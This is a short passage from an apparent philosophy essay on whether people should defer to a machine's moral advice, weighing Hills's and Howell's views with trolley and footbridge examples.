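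Whether people should defer to a machine's moral advice depends partly on how the machine presents its answer and how long they have to think. Hills has no objection to advice that people assess critically, so a machine that explained its reasons and invited the user to challenge them would avoid much of the criticism. Howell accepts that people should defer when a situation is urgent and doing nothing would be disastrous. A bystander with seconds to act has no time to develop her moral understanding, and it matters more to the people on both tracks that she acts rightly than that she can explain why. Someone reading about the footbridge at home has time to think, and she gives up the chance to understand the problem if she copies the chatbot's answer.
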